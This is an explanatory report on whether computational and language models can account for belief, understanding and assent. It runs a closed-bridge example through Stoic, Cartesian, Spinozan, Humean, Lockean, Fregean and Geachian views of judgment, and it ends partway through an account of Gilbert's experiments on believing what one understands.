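# Can computational models of the mind account for belief, understanding and commitment?

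## What the dispute is about

A computational model of the mind describes a mind as a system that holds representations (inner states that stand for things) and transforms them by rules. Critics object that such a model leaves out assent, the step from having a claim in mind to taking it as true. If they are right, the model cannot account for belief, and it may also be unable to account for understanding or for commitment, which here means being answerable for what one has said or judged. Some defenders reply that assent is a kind of processing. Others deny that assent is a separate step.

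### Three systems and one sentence

A driver hears the sentence "The bridge is closed" on the car radio. A route planner, a program that follows rules its engineers wrote, receives the same sentence from a traffic feed. A chatbot receives it from a user, who then asks for the quickest way to the hospital.

All three process the sentence. The driver turns off before the river. She would be surprised to see a lorry coming across the bridge, and if the report proves false she will admit she was wrong. In the planner, a rule matches the words to a stretch of road on the stored map, marks that stretch "closed" and drops every route that crosses it. The mark stays until another message resets it. The chatbot outputs directions over the other crossing. If the user adds that the bridge has reopened, or asks for directions as if it had, the output changes. A new conversation starts without the sentence,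 unless the system keeps notes from old ones.

The dispute is over which of them believes that the bridge is closed, which understands the sentence, and which can be held to it. The driver seems clearly to meet all three conditions and the planner none, although a dispatcher might well say of the planner that "it thinks the bridge is shut". Informed people disagree about the chatbot. The question is hard because all three end up with a route that avoids the bridge, so the route doesn't show what the driver has and the planner lacks.

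### Representations, rules and attitudes

The classical version of the computational view joins two claims, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Computational Theory of Mind*. The first is that to believe something is to stand in a certain functional relation to an inner symbol that means it. The second is that reasoning transforms such symbols by rules that depend only on their form. For example, the rule "from *A* and *if A then B*, derive *B*" applies to any symbols of the right shape, whatever they mean. Mathematicians had found that such rules can preserve truth across large parts of their subject, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 how a machine could follow them. Together these results suggested how a purely physical process could also be sound reasoning, without anything inside the head having to interpret the symbols.

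The idea that thinking is computation is older than the computer. Colombo and Piccinini (2023) write in *The Computational Theory of Mind* that Thomas Hobbes identified thinking with adding and subtracting in the seventeenth century. They credit Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts with first explicitly linking Turing's machines to the study of the mind, in 1943, and describe the present theory as a family of research programmes. Some of these programmes work with sentence-like symbols, and others with patterns of activity in networks, where numerical connection strengths take the place of written rules. This report uses "computational model" and "information-processing model" interchangeably to cover both.

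A representation must be capable of being wrong, and cause and effect alone do not make that possible. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the stock example of a frog with a neural state that is triggered by flies and occasionally by bees. If the state stood for whatever causes it, it would stand for "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Most naturalistic theories therefore appeal to function: the state is about flies because evolution or learning selected it for dealing with flies, so it is in error when a bee triggers it. Designers can assign functions too. The function of the planner's status flag is to track the bridge, so a flag set to "closed" when the bridge is open is incorrect, whether or not anything in the planner amounts to belief.

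The driver believes the proposition that the bridge is closed. A French speaker who believes "le pont est fermé" believes the same proposition. The driver could also hope, fear or doubt that the bridge is closed. Philosophers call these different attitudes to the same content. Representing the bridge as closed determines the content but not the attitude.

Computational theorists also have an account of the attitude. They sometimes say that a believer has a sentence in her "belief box", a figure of speech for how her mind uses the sentence. Suppose the engineers give the planner three lists: confirmed closures, unconfirmed reports and closures to assume in a simulation. The string "bridge closed" can be on any of them, but the program uses it differently on each, and diverts traffic only when it is on the confirmed list. Much of the dispute is about whether a rich enough difference in use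 is the difference between believing something and merely having it in mind, or whether the planner has just stored a symbol in one place instead of another.

### Belief and its neighbours

Several states and acts lie close to belief, and arguments about machines often slide from one to another.

| Term | Meaning | The driver and the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Entertaining | Having a proposition in mind without taking it to be true or false | She wonders whether the bridge is closed. |
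| Belief | The lasting state of taking a proposition to be true | She takes it to be closed, even while she is thinking about lunch. |
| Credence | A degree of confidence, from 0 to 1 | She puts the chance that it is closed at 0.75. |
| Acceptance | A policy of using a proposition as a premise, believed or not | She distrusts the report but plans her trip as if it were true. |
| Conviction | The felt sureness that may accompany a belief | She feels certain that it is closed. |
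| Assertion | Putting a proposition forward as true | She tells a neighbour that it is closed. |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006, revised 2023) gives cases that suggest belief is more than a high credence, or degree of confidence. Credence is commonly measured by bets: a driver whose credence that a bridge is closed is 0.75 should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it is closed and nothing if it is open. Someone with a ticket in a large, fair lottery may put the chance of losing at 0.9999 and still regard the matter as open, yet simply believe that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is lower. Anyone who shares this intuition needs something besides credence to explain belief.

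Acceptance and belief can each occur without the other. Bas van Fraassen argued that scientists often accept a theory as a basis for research without thinking it literally true. Michael Bratman describes a man who believes that a ladder is stable but, because a fall would be serious, does not accept that it is stable until he has checked. Most accounts let a belief persist without any feeling of conviction, since people hold countless beliefs they are not thinking about. Declan Smithies disagrees, and holds that to believe is to feel conviction or to be disposed to feel it.

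Assertion is a public act that people can perform insincerely, but it is still closely tied to belief. G. E. Moore observed in 1942 that there is something absurd in saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". *Assertion and Belief* (2026) uses this example as the starting point for testing language models. The driver would sound just as odd if she said that the bridge was closed but that she did not believe it. Both halves could be true, since the bridge could close without her knowing. The statement sounds odd because people who assert something ordinarily present themselves as believing it. So a system that produces the sentence "The bridge is closed" has produced the form of an assertion, but it remains to be shown whether the system believes it.

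### The omission argument

The critics' case fits into four steps.

1. To believe a proposition is to take it as true, which differs from representing it.
2. A computational model specifies only representations and rules for transforming them.
3. No representation or rule amounts to taking something as true.
4. So a computational model leaves belief out.

Both sides accept part of the first premise. It seems that the driver can wonder whether the bridge is closed before she believes it, and computational theorists distinguish content from attitude for this reason. But "taking as true" can refer to a state she is in or to an act she performs. The encyclopedia's definition of belief, regarding something as true, requires only the state. Critics who say a step is missing make the stronger claim that belief requires the act.

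The argument depends mostly on the third premise. One way to support it is to try to repair the planner. Suppose the engineers attach the tag "true" to the stored sentence. The planner now holds a longer representation, "it is true that the bridge is closed", which a person can entertain without believing it, just as easily as the original. If the engineers add a rule that diverts traffic whenever the tag is present, the critic will answer that a rule takes the machine from one state to the next, and that the machine never judges the tag to be correct. But for the argument to be valid, the premise has to cover representations and rules working together. Even if neither is belief on its own, the combination might be, just as a clock tells the time although no single part of it does.

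Opponents of the argument dispute different parts of it. Spinoza and his modern followers reject the first premise's separation of understanding from belief. They hold that to understand a proposition is already to believe it, and that doubt comes afterwards. Mandelbaum, in *Thinking is Believing*, argues from psychological evidence that people cannot consider a proposition without assenting to it. If so, the driver believed what she heard on the radio as soon as she understood it, and a model of how she understood it does not leave out a further stage of assent.

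Functionalists reject the third premise. They hold that a state is a belief because of its functional role, meaning what typically causes it and what it causes. In their view, the tag and the rule were the right kind of repair but far too small.

A different reply concerns the second premise. Some philosophers hold that belief depends on a system's history, others that it depends on the system's standing among people who can hold it to what it says. They can grant that representations and rules alone are not enough for belief, and can even accept the argument's conclusion about the model, but they dispute its account of what is missing. Two systems could go through identical inner states even if only one had learned those states by dealing with bridges, or only one was answerable to anyone for its reports. On this reply, the second premise describes too little of the system because it omits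 this history or standing, not because it omits an inner act of assent.

A model of a planner can leave out belief even if the planner has beliefs, just as a road map leaves out the weather. To conclude that the planner has no beliefs, a critic must also assume that the model describes everything about the planner that bears on belief. That assumption may seem safe for a small program whose every rule an engineer wrote, but it is much less safe for a system that nobody wrote line by line.

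### How a language model works

A language model is such a system. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and it processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list at each layer. A mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so in "The bridge is closed, so take the", the numbers for "closed" come to reflect that "bridge" came before. From the final layer, the network computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). In this example, a good model gives "ferry" a high probability and "aardvark" almost none. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the network over a vast body of text and gradually adjusts the connections to reduce the average of −log P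 for the tokens that actually came next. In posttraining, developers train the network further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. To produce a reply, the system picks a probable token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Some writers draw a quick conclusion from facts like these. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, held that a bare language model does not really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence ...". He distinguished predicting that "Burundi" will follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing where Burundi lies.

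Predicting text is different from tracking the truth, but it does not follow that a system trained to predict text fails to track the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this inference wrongly treats a system's training objective as showing how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth about many things, partly because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. Similarly, a network trained to predict how traffic reports continue might do better if some of its inner states tracked which bridge is closed. Finding out whether any do requires examining the trained network, because the objective alone does not settle the question.

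Millière and Buckner call the mistake the redescription fallacy and say it also neglects posttraining. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, make the same point by comparing language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to refine it for play. They hold that WD-40 is still a water displacer, though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never reworked it for that use. Language models are like Play-Doh because developers go on to optimise them for answering questions. This is a good reply to the claim that language models only predict the next token. It does not bear on whether they have beliefs, since a thing can have the function of answering questions without believing anything, as a printed timetable does.

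Even without posttraining, next-token prediction requires more of a model than it seems to. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that models that minimise next-token loss produce output indistinguishable from the training text, even to tests that examine many tokens at a time, because any test that could still tell the two apart would reveal a way to lower the loss further. Good prediction one token at a time therefore brings coherence over longer passages. But the theorem only concerns likeness to the training text, so if that text contains false reports about bridges, a model that matches it perfectly will reproduce them.

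None of this shows that the chatbot has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein say that language models may turn out to have no states that deserve the name. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether a model has inner representations and whether it has robust dispositions to act, and the training objective settles neither question. Shanahan had a further reason for his verdict, which is that a bare model has no access to an external reality against which to measure its words. The objection to the word "only" does not refute that argument. It also does not refute the main premise of *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, in which Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a speaker's intentions settle what ambiguous words mean. For example, a sailor who says that the bridge is closed may be talking about part of his ship. Their other premise, that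 language models lack such intentions, rests partly on how developers train the models, and to that extent it needs evidence from the trained systems themselves.

Training does matter in another way if a history of selection determines what an inner state is about, as many theories of representation hold. Training a model to predict text appears to select states for keeping track of text. Millière and Buckner report a proposal that posttraining can change this, because it favours states that contribute to factually accurate answers. On that proposal, whether a state in the chatbot stands for the bridge or only for the word "bridge" depends partly on what its developers rewarded.

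## Assent as a separate act of the mind

The first premise of the omission argument distinguishes having a proposition in mind from taking it as true. Philosophers made that distinction long before anyone compared minds to computers, but they disagreed about what a person adds when she takes a proposition as true. Some thought that she makes a choice, others that she has a feeling or performs a basic kind of mental act. Spinoza rejected the distinction.

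### Impressions and assent in the Stoics

The Stoics, a school that Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, held that people receive impressions involuntarily and then give or withhold assent. In the second century AD, the Roman writer Gellius described in *Noctes Atticae* a sea crossing during which a storm filled his ship with water. A well-known Stoic on board turned pale like the other passengers but did not wail as they did. When Gellius later asked him why, the philosopher took out a book of Epictetus's discourses. According to Epictetus, a sudden crash or news of danger forces an impression on anybody, and even a wise man shrinks from it before reason can act, but whether he assents is up to him. A fool agrees that things are as dreadful as they first look, while a wise man refuses and keeps the opinion he already had. On this view, a driver who flinches at a report that a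 bridge has collapsed does not yet believe the report.

Shogry (2018), in *What do our impressions say?*, argues that for the Stoics the belief that *p* comes from assenting to the impression that *p* and takes its whole content from that impression, so assent adds no information. He imagines two people who hear Mozart on the radio. Amy, a music theorist, comes to believe that this is the second movement of the clarinet concerto. John, who has never listened to such music, believes only that it is slow, or perhaps that it sounds sad. On Shogry's reading, the Stoics thought that Amy and John interpret the music differently before either of them assents, because an adult's concepts shape the impression itself. A sentence could therefore state what the impression conveys, and the hearer has only to endorse it or not. Other scholars think that the impression also has sensory content of a different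 kind.

The Stoics thought a physical mind could assent. They took the soul to be a body, and an impression to be a physical change in its ruling part, which they located in the chest. So one can hold that assent is a separate act and still expect a physical process to carry it out.

Zeno used his hand to illustrate the stages from impression to knowledge. In Cicero's account, which CAMWS, an association of classicists, gives in translation, he held out his hand with the fingers spread and said that an impression was like this. He drew the fingers in a little for assent, then made a fist for the firm grasp he called *katalepsis*. Finally, he clasped the fist with his other hand and said that this was knowledge, which only the wise possess. *The Left Hand of Zeno*, a study of the passage, matches the open hand to the Greek term *phantasia* (impression) and the slightly closed one to *sunkatathesis*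 (assent). The gesture proves nothing, but it suggests that assent adds nothing to the impression, because Zeno begins to close his hand without putting anything into it.

For the Stoics, a firm grasp required an impression that was true and could not have been false. The sceptics of Plato's Academy replied that no impression has that guarantee, and that a wise person should therefore withhold assent. Both schools assumed that people can withhold it.

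### Descartes on the will and error

In the fourth of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), René Descartes used a similar division to explain why people make mistakes. He had argued that God made him and does not deceive. It seemed to follow that God could not have given him a faculty that leads to error when used properly, yet he often erred.

Descartes held that judging takes two faculties. The understanding apprehends ideas without affirming or denying them, so it contains no error in the strict sense. The will affirms or denies what the understanding presents. He found his understanding narrow but could not conceive of a will more ample than his own, and he went wrong when he affirmed something he had not clearly perceived. He blamed such errors on how he used the two faculties, not on a defect in either. He counted even a true judgment as a misuse of the will if the person who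 made it lacked a clear perception, because that person was right only by chance.

On this account, the driver who hears the radio report acquires the idea of a closed bridge. Even if the bridge is open, she makes a mistake only if she affirms that idea. Because she could have held back, she can be held responsible for the mistake and, more generally, for what she believes.

Descartes did not think people can believe whatever they like. When he considered whether he existed, he "could not but judge" that he did, because his clear understanding was followed by a strong inclination of the will. He regarded this as a high degree of freedom. By contrast, he had found no reason to favor either answer to whether his thinking nature was the same thing as his body, so he was indifferent between affirming it, denying it and making no judgment.

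Assent is easiest to notice as a separate act when the evidence is inconclusive. When the evidence is overwhelming, clear perception and affirmation occur together, and one can fairly ask why we should think they are distinct. Descartes's answer was partly theological, since the distinction let him blame his own use of the will for his errors instead of blaming God. A reader who does not share that concern needs another reason, and the obvious one is that people seem able to suspend judgment about ideas they fully understand.

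### Spinoza's denial

Spinoza, in *Ethics* (1677), denied that people have a separate power of assent. He first argued that "the will" is only a general name for particular acts of affirming and denying, just as "stone-ness" is a general name for what stones have in common. He then asked whether a particular affirmation is anything more than an idea. In Proposition 49 of the second part, he answered that the mind contains no affirmation or negation beyond what an idea involves simply as an idea.

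Spinoza's test case is the affirmation that the three angles of a triangle equal two right angles. Nobody can affirm this without the idea of a triangle, and he claims that the idea of a triangle must also involve this affirmation. Since neither can exist without the other, the affirmation belongs to the essence of the idea. He adds that he picked the example at random, so the same must hold for every affirmation. He concludes that the will and the intellect are one and the same.

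The triangle example does not look chosen at random, because the sum of the angles follows from what a triangle is, while a bridge can be a bridge without being closed. Even with triangles, a child seems to have some idea of the shape before learning anything about its angles, though Spinoza could reply that the child's idea is incomplete.

Spinoza is more persuasive in the scholium, his commentary on the proposition, where he answers objections. One objection is that imagining a winged horse does not amount to granting that one exists, so granting it must be a further act. Spinoza replies that to perceive a winged horse is already to affirm that the horse has wings. His example is a child who imagines the horse and perceives nothing else. Since nothing in the child's mind excludes the horse's existence, the child will regard it as present and be unable to doubt it. Spinoza would not call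 the child certain, because he takes certainty to be more than a lack of doubt. On his account, someone else can imagine the same horse and deny or doubt that it exists only if she also has an idea that excludes its existence, or perceives that her idea of the horse is inadequate.

Spinoza concludes that suspending judgment is a perception and not a free act, and he cites dreams as evidence. He says nobody thinks that a dreamer can freely suspend judgment about the dream, but people do suspend it when they dream that they are dreaming.

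Suppose the driver hears that the bridge is closed and then sees a lorry coming off it. Descartes would say that she has an idea of a closed bridge and is holding back her will. Spinoza would say that she has two conflicting ideas. Both accounts describe her hesitation, but they disagree about the moment before she saw the lorry, when she had understood the report and had no evidence against it. Descartes allows that she might have had the idea then without affirming it, while Spinoza does not. Psychologists have since designed experiments to find out who was right.

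If Spinoza was right, a model that included the driver's ideas and the conflicts between them would need no separate part for assent. But he would not have counted the sentence stored in a route planner as an idea. He thought that words and images in the brain consist only of bodily motions, and he warned readers not to confuse them with ideas. He also mocked opponents for treating ideas as "mute pictures on a panel". So his view helps the defender of computational models only if a computational representation is more than a picture or a string of words, which is part of what the critics deny.

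### Hume on belief as a way of conceiving

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), thought that people can conceive of something without believing it, but that believing it adds no extra idea. He held that if one person reads a book as a romance and another reads it as true history, both receive the same ideas in the same order, but the second conceives them in a livelier way. He defined a belief as a lively idea associated with a present impression. On this account, hearing the announcer's voice enlivens the driver's idea of the closed bridge because she has learned from experience to connect that voice with real closures.

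Hume argued that belief could not be one more idea, because people can join any idea to any other at will. If belief were an idea, they could attach it to anything and so believe whatever they pleased. In his later *Enquiry* he observed that we can imagine a man's head on a horse's body but cannot make ourselves believe that such an animal ever lived.

Liveliness is a poor mark of belief, because fiction can be vivid without being believed. A good novel about a collapsing bridge may be far livelier than a council newsletter's notice about a bridge, but the reader believes only the notice. Hume knew of this problem and replied that even the most vivid poetry does not feel the way belief feels. In an appendix to the *Treatise* he tried other words for the feeling, such as firmness and steadiness, but admitted that he could not explain it perfectly. He also said that belief gives ideas more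 influence over the passions and lets them govern what people do. This distinguishes the notice from the novel better, because only the notice makes the reader change her route. But if influence on action marks the difference, the account no longer needs liveliness, and belief seems to depend on an idea's effects.

### Whether assent has degrees

Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), held that assent has degrees and should be as strong as the grounds for it. It would not have degrees if it were an act like signing a letter, which a person either does or does not do. Locke said that people rightly have "assurance" when everyone who mentions a thing reports it and it fits with constant experience, as when all the English say that it froze in England last winter. People have "confidence" when a thing is usually so and many trustworthy witnesses attest to it. When witnesses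 contradict one another or common experience, people must weigh the evidence, and the result may be belief, conjecture, doubt or disbelief. Locke added that testimony gets weaker as it passes from person to person, and gave the example of English courts, which would accept an attested copy of a record but not a copy of that copy. By his rule, the driver should trust the radio less if the announcer is passing on a caller's rumour.

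Locke thought it was enough for people to have weighed their evidence fairly once and to remember the result, without keeping all the evidence in mind. He also saw less room for choice in assent than Descartes did. He wrote that strong and consistent testimony leaves people as little liberty to believe or disbelieve as a proof does.

John Henry Newman, a theologian and later a cardinal, attacked this view in *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent* (1870). In the chapter *Assent considered as Unconditional*, he contrasts inferring a conclusion, which means accepting it on condition that the premises hold, with assenting to it, which means accepting it unconditionally. An earlier chapter, *Assent considered as Apprehensive*, adds that a person cannot assent to a proposition without interpreting its terms in some way.

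Newman argues that assent and inference are separate acts because each occurs without the other. People go on assenting to things long after they have forgotten their reasons. Sometimes they stop assenting although the reasons seem as strong as ever. A mathematician who has checked a long and difficult proof may assent only to the probability that he has reasoned correctly, and wait for his colleagues to agree before he assents to the theorem, even though their agreement adds nothing to his grasp of the proof. When people hear an argument that is good but not good enough, they often do not assent at all, whereas Locke would have them assent a little.

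Newman concluded that assent has no degrees. He said that apparent partial assent to a proposition is full assent to a different proposition about how probable the first one is. On his account, a driver who puts the chance of a closure at 75 per cent fully assents to "there is a 75 per cent chance that the bridge is closed", rather than partly assenting to "the bridge is closed". He also thought that people who say there was a fire in the town last night, and then add that at least the morning papers say so, have not really assented, because they decline to take responsibility for the statement.

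Newman explained differences in the strength of belief by what surrounds an assent, such as emotion, habit and imagination. His contrast between notional and real assent is part of this explanation. A person gives notional assent to a proposition she grasps in the abstract, and real assent to something that has impressed itself on her imagination. The driver may assent notionally to the claim that floods destroy bridges, and her assent may become real when she sees a flood carry one away. Newman applied the distinction to religious faith, but according to a later Gifford lecture it extends to propositions on almost any subject. Both kinds of assent are equally unconditional, and real assent is not a higher degree of notional assent.

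The philosopher H. H. Price defended Locke in another lecture of the series, *Degrees of Assent*. He granted that Locke had been inconsistent in allowing people to assent to near-certainties as firmly as if they were proven, and that recognising reasons to expect rain is different from expecting it. But he did not think this ruled out degrees of assent. People ordinarily distinguish between suspecting something, thinking it, being almost sure and being completely sure. They can also say how surprised they would be to find they were wrong. At the bottom of the scale, someone who hears blackbirds giving their alarm call around a hawthorn bush at dusk may say that he would not be altogether surprised if there were an owl in it.

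Price also asked how facts about the way people assent could refute a rule about the way they ought to. He answered on Newman's behalf that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so if assent is all or nothing, nobody can be obliged to follow Locke's rule. The dispute therefore depends on whether Newman can show that every apparent case of partial assent is really something else. Newman's method requires each hesitant person to have a thought about probability. That seems too much to ask of a small child who half expects her father to be home for supper, so Price and Locke have the stronger argument on this point.

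Newman complained that teaching degrees of assent tends to destroy assent as an act of the mind. If assent only rises and falls with the evidence, the step that critics say computational models lack begins to resemble a quantity a model could track. His example of the mathematician still presents a difficulty for such a model, because a system could calculate that the evidence favours a claim without yet believing it.

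### Brentano and Frege on judgment

Descartes treated assent as an act of will, and Hume treated it as a quality of ideas. Franz Brentano, in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), treated it as a basic kind of mental act. He distinguished presentation, in which something is simply before the mind, from judgment, in which the person accepts or rejects it. Every judgment rests on a presentation, since nobody can accept or reject what is not before her mind, but the judgment relates her to the same object in a new way.

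The traditional alternative was that judging means combining a subject with a predicate. Brentano argued that combining them is neither sufficient nor necessary for judgment. Someone can think of a closed bridge, which combines two notions, without judging anything. And a person who judges that God exists does not add the notion of existence to that of God, but accepts the God she was already thinking of. If he is right, combining ideas is not enough to produce a judgment, however many are combined.

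Gottlob Frege included the distinction in the notation of modern logic. In his *Begriffsschrift* (1879), a horizontal line in front of a formula marks it as a content that someone could judge. A short vertical line at the left end of the horizontal one, the judgment stroke, shows that the writer judges it to be true. If *A* stands for the content that the bridge is closed, then:

- — *A* puts forward the thought that the bridge is closed, without any judgment about it;
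- ⊢ *A* expresses the judgment that the bridge is closed.

Frege's judgment stroke is separate from the content the writer judges. It can go only in front of a whole formula, so his notation does not allow "if ⊢ *A*, then *B*".

In a 1918 essay usually translated as "The Thought", Frege separated grasping a thought, acknowledging that it is true, and asserting it to others. Yes-or-no questions show the difference between the first two. "Is the bridge closed?" expresses the same thought as "The bridge is closed", and a person has to grasp that thought before looking for the answer. Scientists also often understand a hypothesis before they accept it, sometimes for years. Unlike the argument in the *Meditations*, this case for the first premise does not depend on free will or on the origin of error.

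Brentano held that rejecting something is a different act from accepting it. Frege disagreed. He held that to deny that the bridge is closed is just to judge that it is not closed, so "not" belongs to the content. In support, he noted that people can use negative clauses without denying anything. The driver can say "If the bridge is not closed, I will be home by six" without denying that it is closed.

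### Geach on asserted and unasserted sentences

Peter Geach generalised this in a 1965 paper called "Assertion", and credited the idea to Frege. His point was that a proposition can occur in someone's speech or thinking, now asserted and now unasserted, and still be the same proposition. A simple argument shows why logic requires this:

1. If the bridge is closed, the ferry will be crowded.
2. The bridge is closed.
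3. So the ferry will be crowded.

*Modus ponens* is the rule that takes a reasoner from *A* and *if A then B* to *B*. If *A* is "the bridge is closed", those words occur in both premises. A person who puts forward the first premise asserts that the bridge is closed, but a person who puts forward only the conditional does not, and she could say it even if she knew the bridge was open.

The words "the bridge is closed" have the same content when they stand alone as a premise and when they appear in the premise "If the bridge is closed, the ferry will be crowded". Only their force changes, meaning what the speaker does with that content, such as asserting it, asking about it or supposing it. Assertion cannot be part of what the words mean in both premises, because someone who says the conditional is not claiming that the bridge is closed. Nor can it be part of their meaning only in the plain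 premise, because the words would then mean different things in the two premises, and the conclusion that the ferry will be crowded would not follow. The argument would fail in the same way as "Banks lend money; this river has two banks; so this river lends money", which uses "banks" in two senses.

People easily overlook the difference between asserting something and merely supposing it. Newman, for example, treated "If this man is in a consumption, his days are numbered" as equivalent to "Of this consumptive patient the days are numbered". Price pointed out that only the second commits the speaker to the man's being ill. Similarly, a speaker asserts that a bridge is closed by saying "because the bridge is closed", but not by saying "if the bridge is closed".

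Geach's point also raises a problem for Spinoza. A driver with no news of the bridge can accept the conditional. To do so, she must understand the clause "the bridge is closed", and she has no idea that excludes its truth. Spinoza's account seems to imply that she affirms the clause and so should expect a crowded ferry, but she does not. Spinoza could answer that she perceives her idea of the closed bridge to be inadequate, since she has no news. That answer is consistent, but it requires people to perceive an inadequacy every time they understand an "if". Some recent philosophers, including Peter Hanks, give a related reply. They hold that saying of the bridge that it is closed by nature commits the speaker, and that the word "if" cancels the commitment. Even they must distinguish a commitment that is in force from one that the speaker has cancelled, so they still need something besides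 the words to mark the difference.

### The regress argument

Adding the tag "true" to the planner's stored sentence only made the sentence longer. The view that a person assents to a proposition by having a further thought about it, such as "and this is true", has the same problem and leads to a regress.

1. The driver has in mind the content *the bridge is closed*.
2. According to the proposal, she assents to it when she adds the content *and this is true*.
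3. She now has in mind a larger content: *the bridge is closed, and this is true*.
4. A person can entertain that larger content without taking it to be true, just as she could entertain the original.
5. So the addition did not amount to assent. Any further addition produces a still larger content, to which step 4 applies again.

Stronger wording does not turn a thought into assent, because the driver can wonder about the stronger thought too. She can wonder whether it is certain that the bridge is closed, whether the evidence proves it, or even whether she really believes it. Frege noticed that adding the word "true" has especially little effect, because "It is true that the bridge is closed" seems to express exactly the same thought as "The bridge is closed". Newman came close to this argument when he said, in discussing conditional assent, that a condition can become part of what a person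 assents to but not part of the assenting.

A special sign for assertion cannot stop the regress either. Donald Davidson observed that if a language had a sign meant to guarantee that a speaker was really asserting something, actors and jokers would use it at once. Frege's judgment stroke records a judgment when an honest logician writes it, but anyone can copy it without judging anything.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Descartes thought that he could not clearly consider his own existence without affirming it, so perhaps there are some contents that people cannot merely entertain. But the argument relies only on ordinary contents like the one about the bridge, and adding "and this is true" to one of those does not make it compel assent. Spinoza goes further and denies that anyone merely entertains even the original content. If he is right, the regress never starts. But he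 would still accept the argument's conclusion, because he too thinks affirmation is not a second idea that people add to the first.

So the argument shows that assent is not content. This supports the first premise of the omission argument, because it means that believing a proposition takes more than representing it, however much the representation includes. But the argument does not show that assent is a separate act. Assent might be an act of will, a feeling of the kind Hume described, or a way of using a content, such as drawing conclusions from it and planning around it.

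A puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 makes that last possibility clearer. A tortoise accepts *A* and accepts *if A then B*, but declines to accept *B*. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if both of those are true then *B* must be true. The tortoise accepts this too, but still declines to accept *B*, and he could go on accepting such premises forever without reaching the conclusion. The usual lesson is that reasoning takes rules of inference as well as premises, and that following a rule means doing something with the premises rather than adding another one. Nobody infers from the puzzle that reasoning requires a mysterious extra ingredient.

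Functionalists apply the same lesson to assent. On their account, the driver believes that the bridge is closed because of how her mind uses that content. Using a content does not add to it, so the regress does not threaten their account. For the same reason, the regress supports only half of the omission argument's third premise. It rules out explaining assent by longer representations, but not by richer rules for using them. Critics who think no set of rules could amount to assent therefore need a separate argument.

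## Experiments on whether people believe whatever they understand

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert treated the dispute between Descartes and Spinoza as a question about the order of events in the mind. If people first understand a statement and only then believe it, a distraction might interrupt them between the two steps. Their beliefs afterwards should show which philosopher was right.

### Two models and their predictions

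*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares the mind to a library with a few novels among many factual books. The librarian could put a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on every factual book, so an untagged book is one that nobody has read yet. Or she could tag only the novels. That takes less work, but a new novel will pass for a factual book until she has read it.

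The library with two colours stands for the Cartesian model, in which a person understands a statement, assesses it, and then marks it as true or false. The other library stands for the Spinozan model, in which understanding a statement includes believing it, and rejecting it is a later step that takes effort.

If nothing interferes, the two models give the same results. Suppose the driver hears that the bridge is closed, and the announcer then says that the report was false. On either model, she ends up rejecting the report. Now suppose that her phone rings just as the announcer corrects it. On the Cartesian model, she has understood the report but has not finished judging it, so she should be left undecided, just as she would be if the phone had interrupted a confirmation. On the Spinozan model, interrupting a confirmation makes no difference, because she already believes the report. But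 interrupting a correction may stop her from rejecting the report, and then she will go on believing that the bridge is closed.

The Spinozan model predicts that distraction will make people mistake falsehoods for truths, but not truths for falsehoods. It also predicts that rejecting a statement takes longer than believing it, that a warning in advance will not prevent the initial belief, and that people who never learn whether a statement is true will treat it as true.

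Neither the Cartesian nor the Spinozan model exactly matches what the philosopher wrote, but the experiments test the models regardless of who first held them. Spinoza thought that one idea excludes another, and did not describe rejecting an idea as a separate operation that takes effort. Mandelbaum notes that at least one historian, Alan Nelson, doubts that Descartes held the view psychologists have named after him.

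### Invented words and smiling faces

In their first experiment, Gilbert and colleagues told 35 women students that they would be learning words of the Hopi language. The words were nonsense, so the students could not use what they already knew to judge the definitions. A computer showed 28 sentences, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", for eight seconds each. After most of them, the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after that label, and the student had to press a button as fast as she could. Later she answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" by choosing "true", "false", "no information" (she had seen the sentence but not learned whether it was true) or "never seen".

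In the second experiment, twenty women students, two of whom the researchers later excluded, watched videos of 16 smiling men and learned which were really happy and which were faking. The label came before the face on some trials and after it on others. The students also sometimes had to classify a tone as high or low. The table gives the percentage of items that students later classified correctly.

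| Experiment | True, no tone | True, tone | False, no tone | False, tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | 55 | 58 | 55 | 35 |
| Smiling faces | 60 | 65 | 65 | 35 |

In both experiments, the tone impaired memory for falsehoods but not for truths, as the Spinozan model predicts. Knowing in advance that a smile was fake did not help.

Gilbert and colleagues considered whether students had guessed "true" when they could not remember. Two results counted against this. When asked about definitions they had never seen, students claimed that 8 per cent were false and only 3 per cent were true. Students also took no longer to call an interrupted falsehood true than to make the same mistake about an uninterrupted one.

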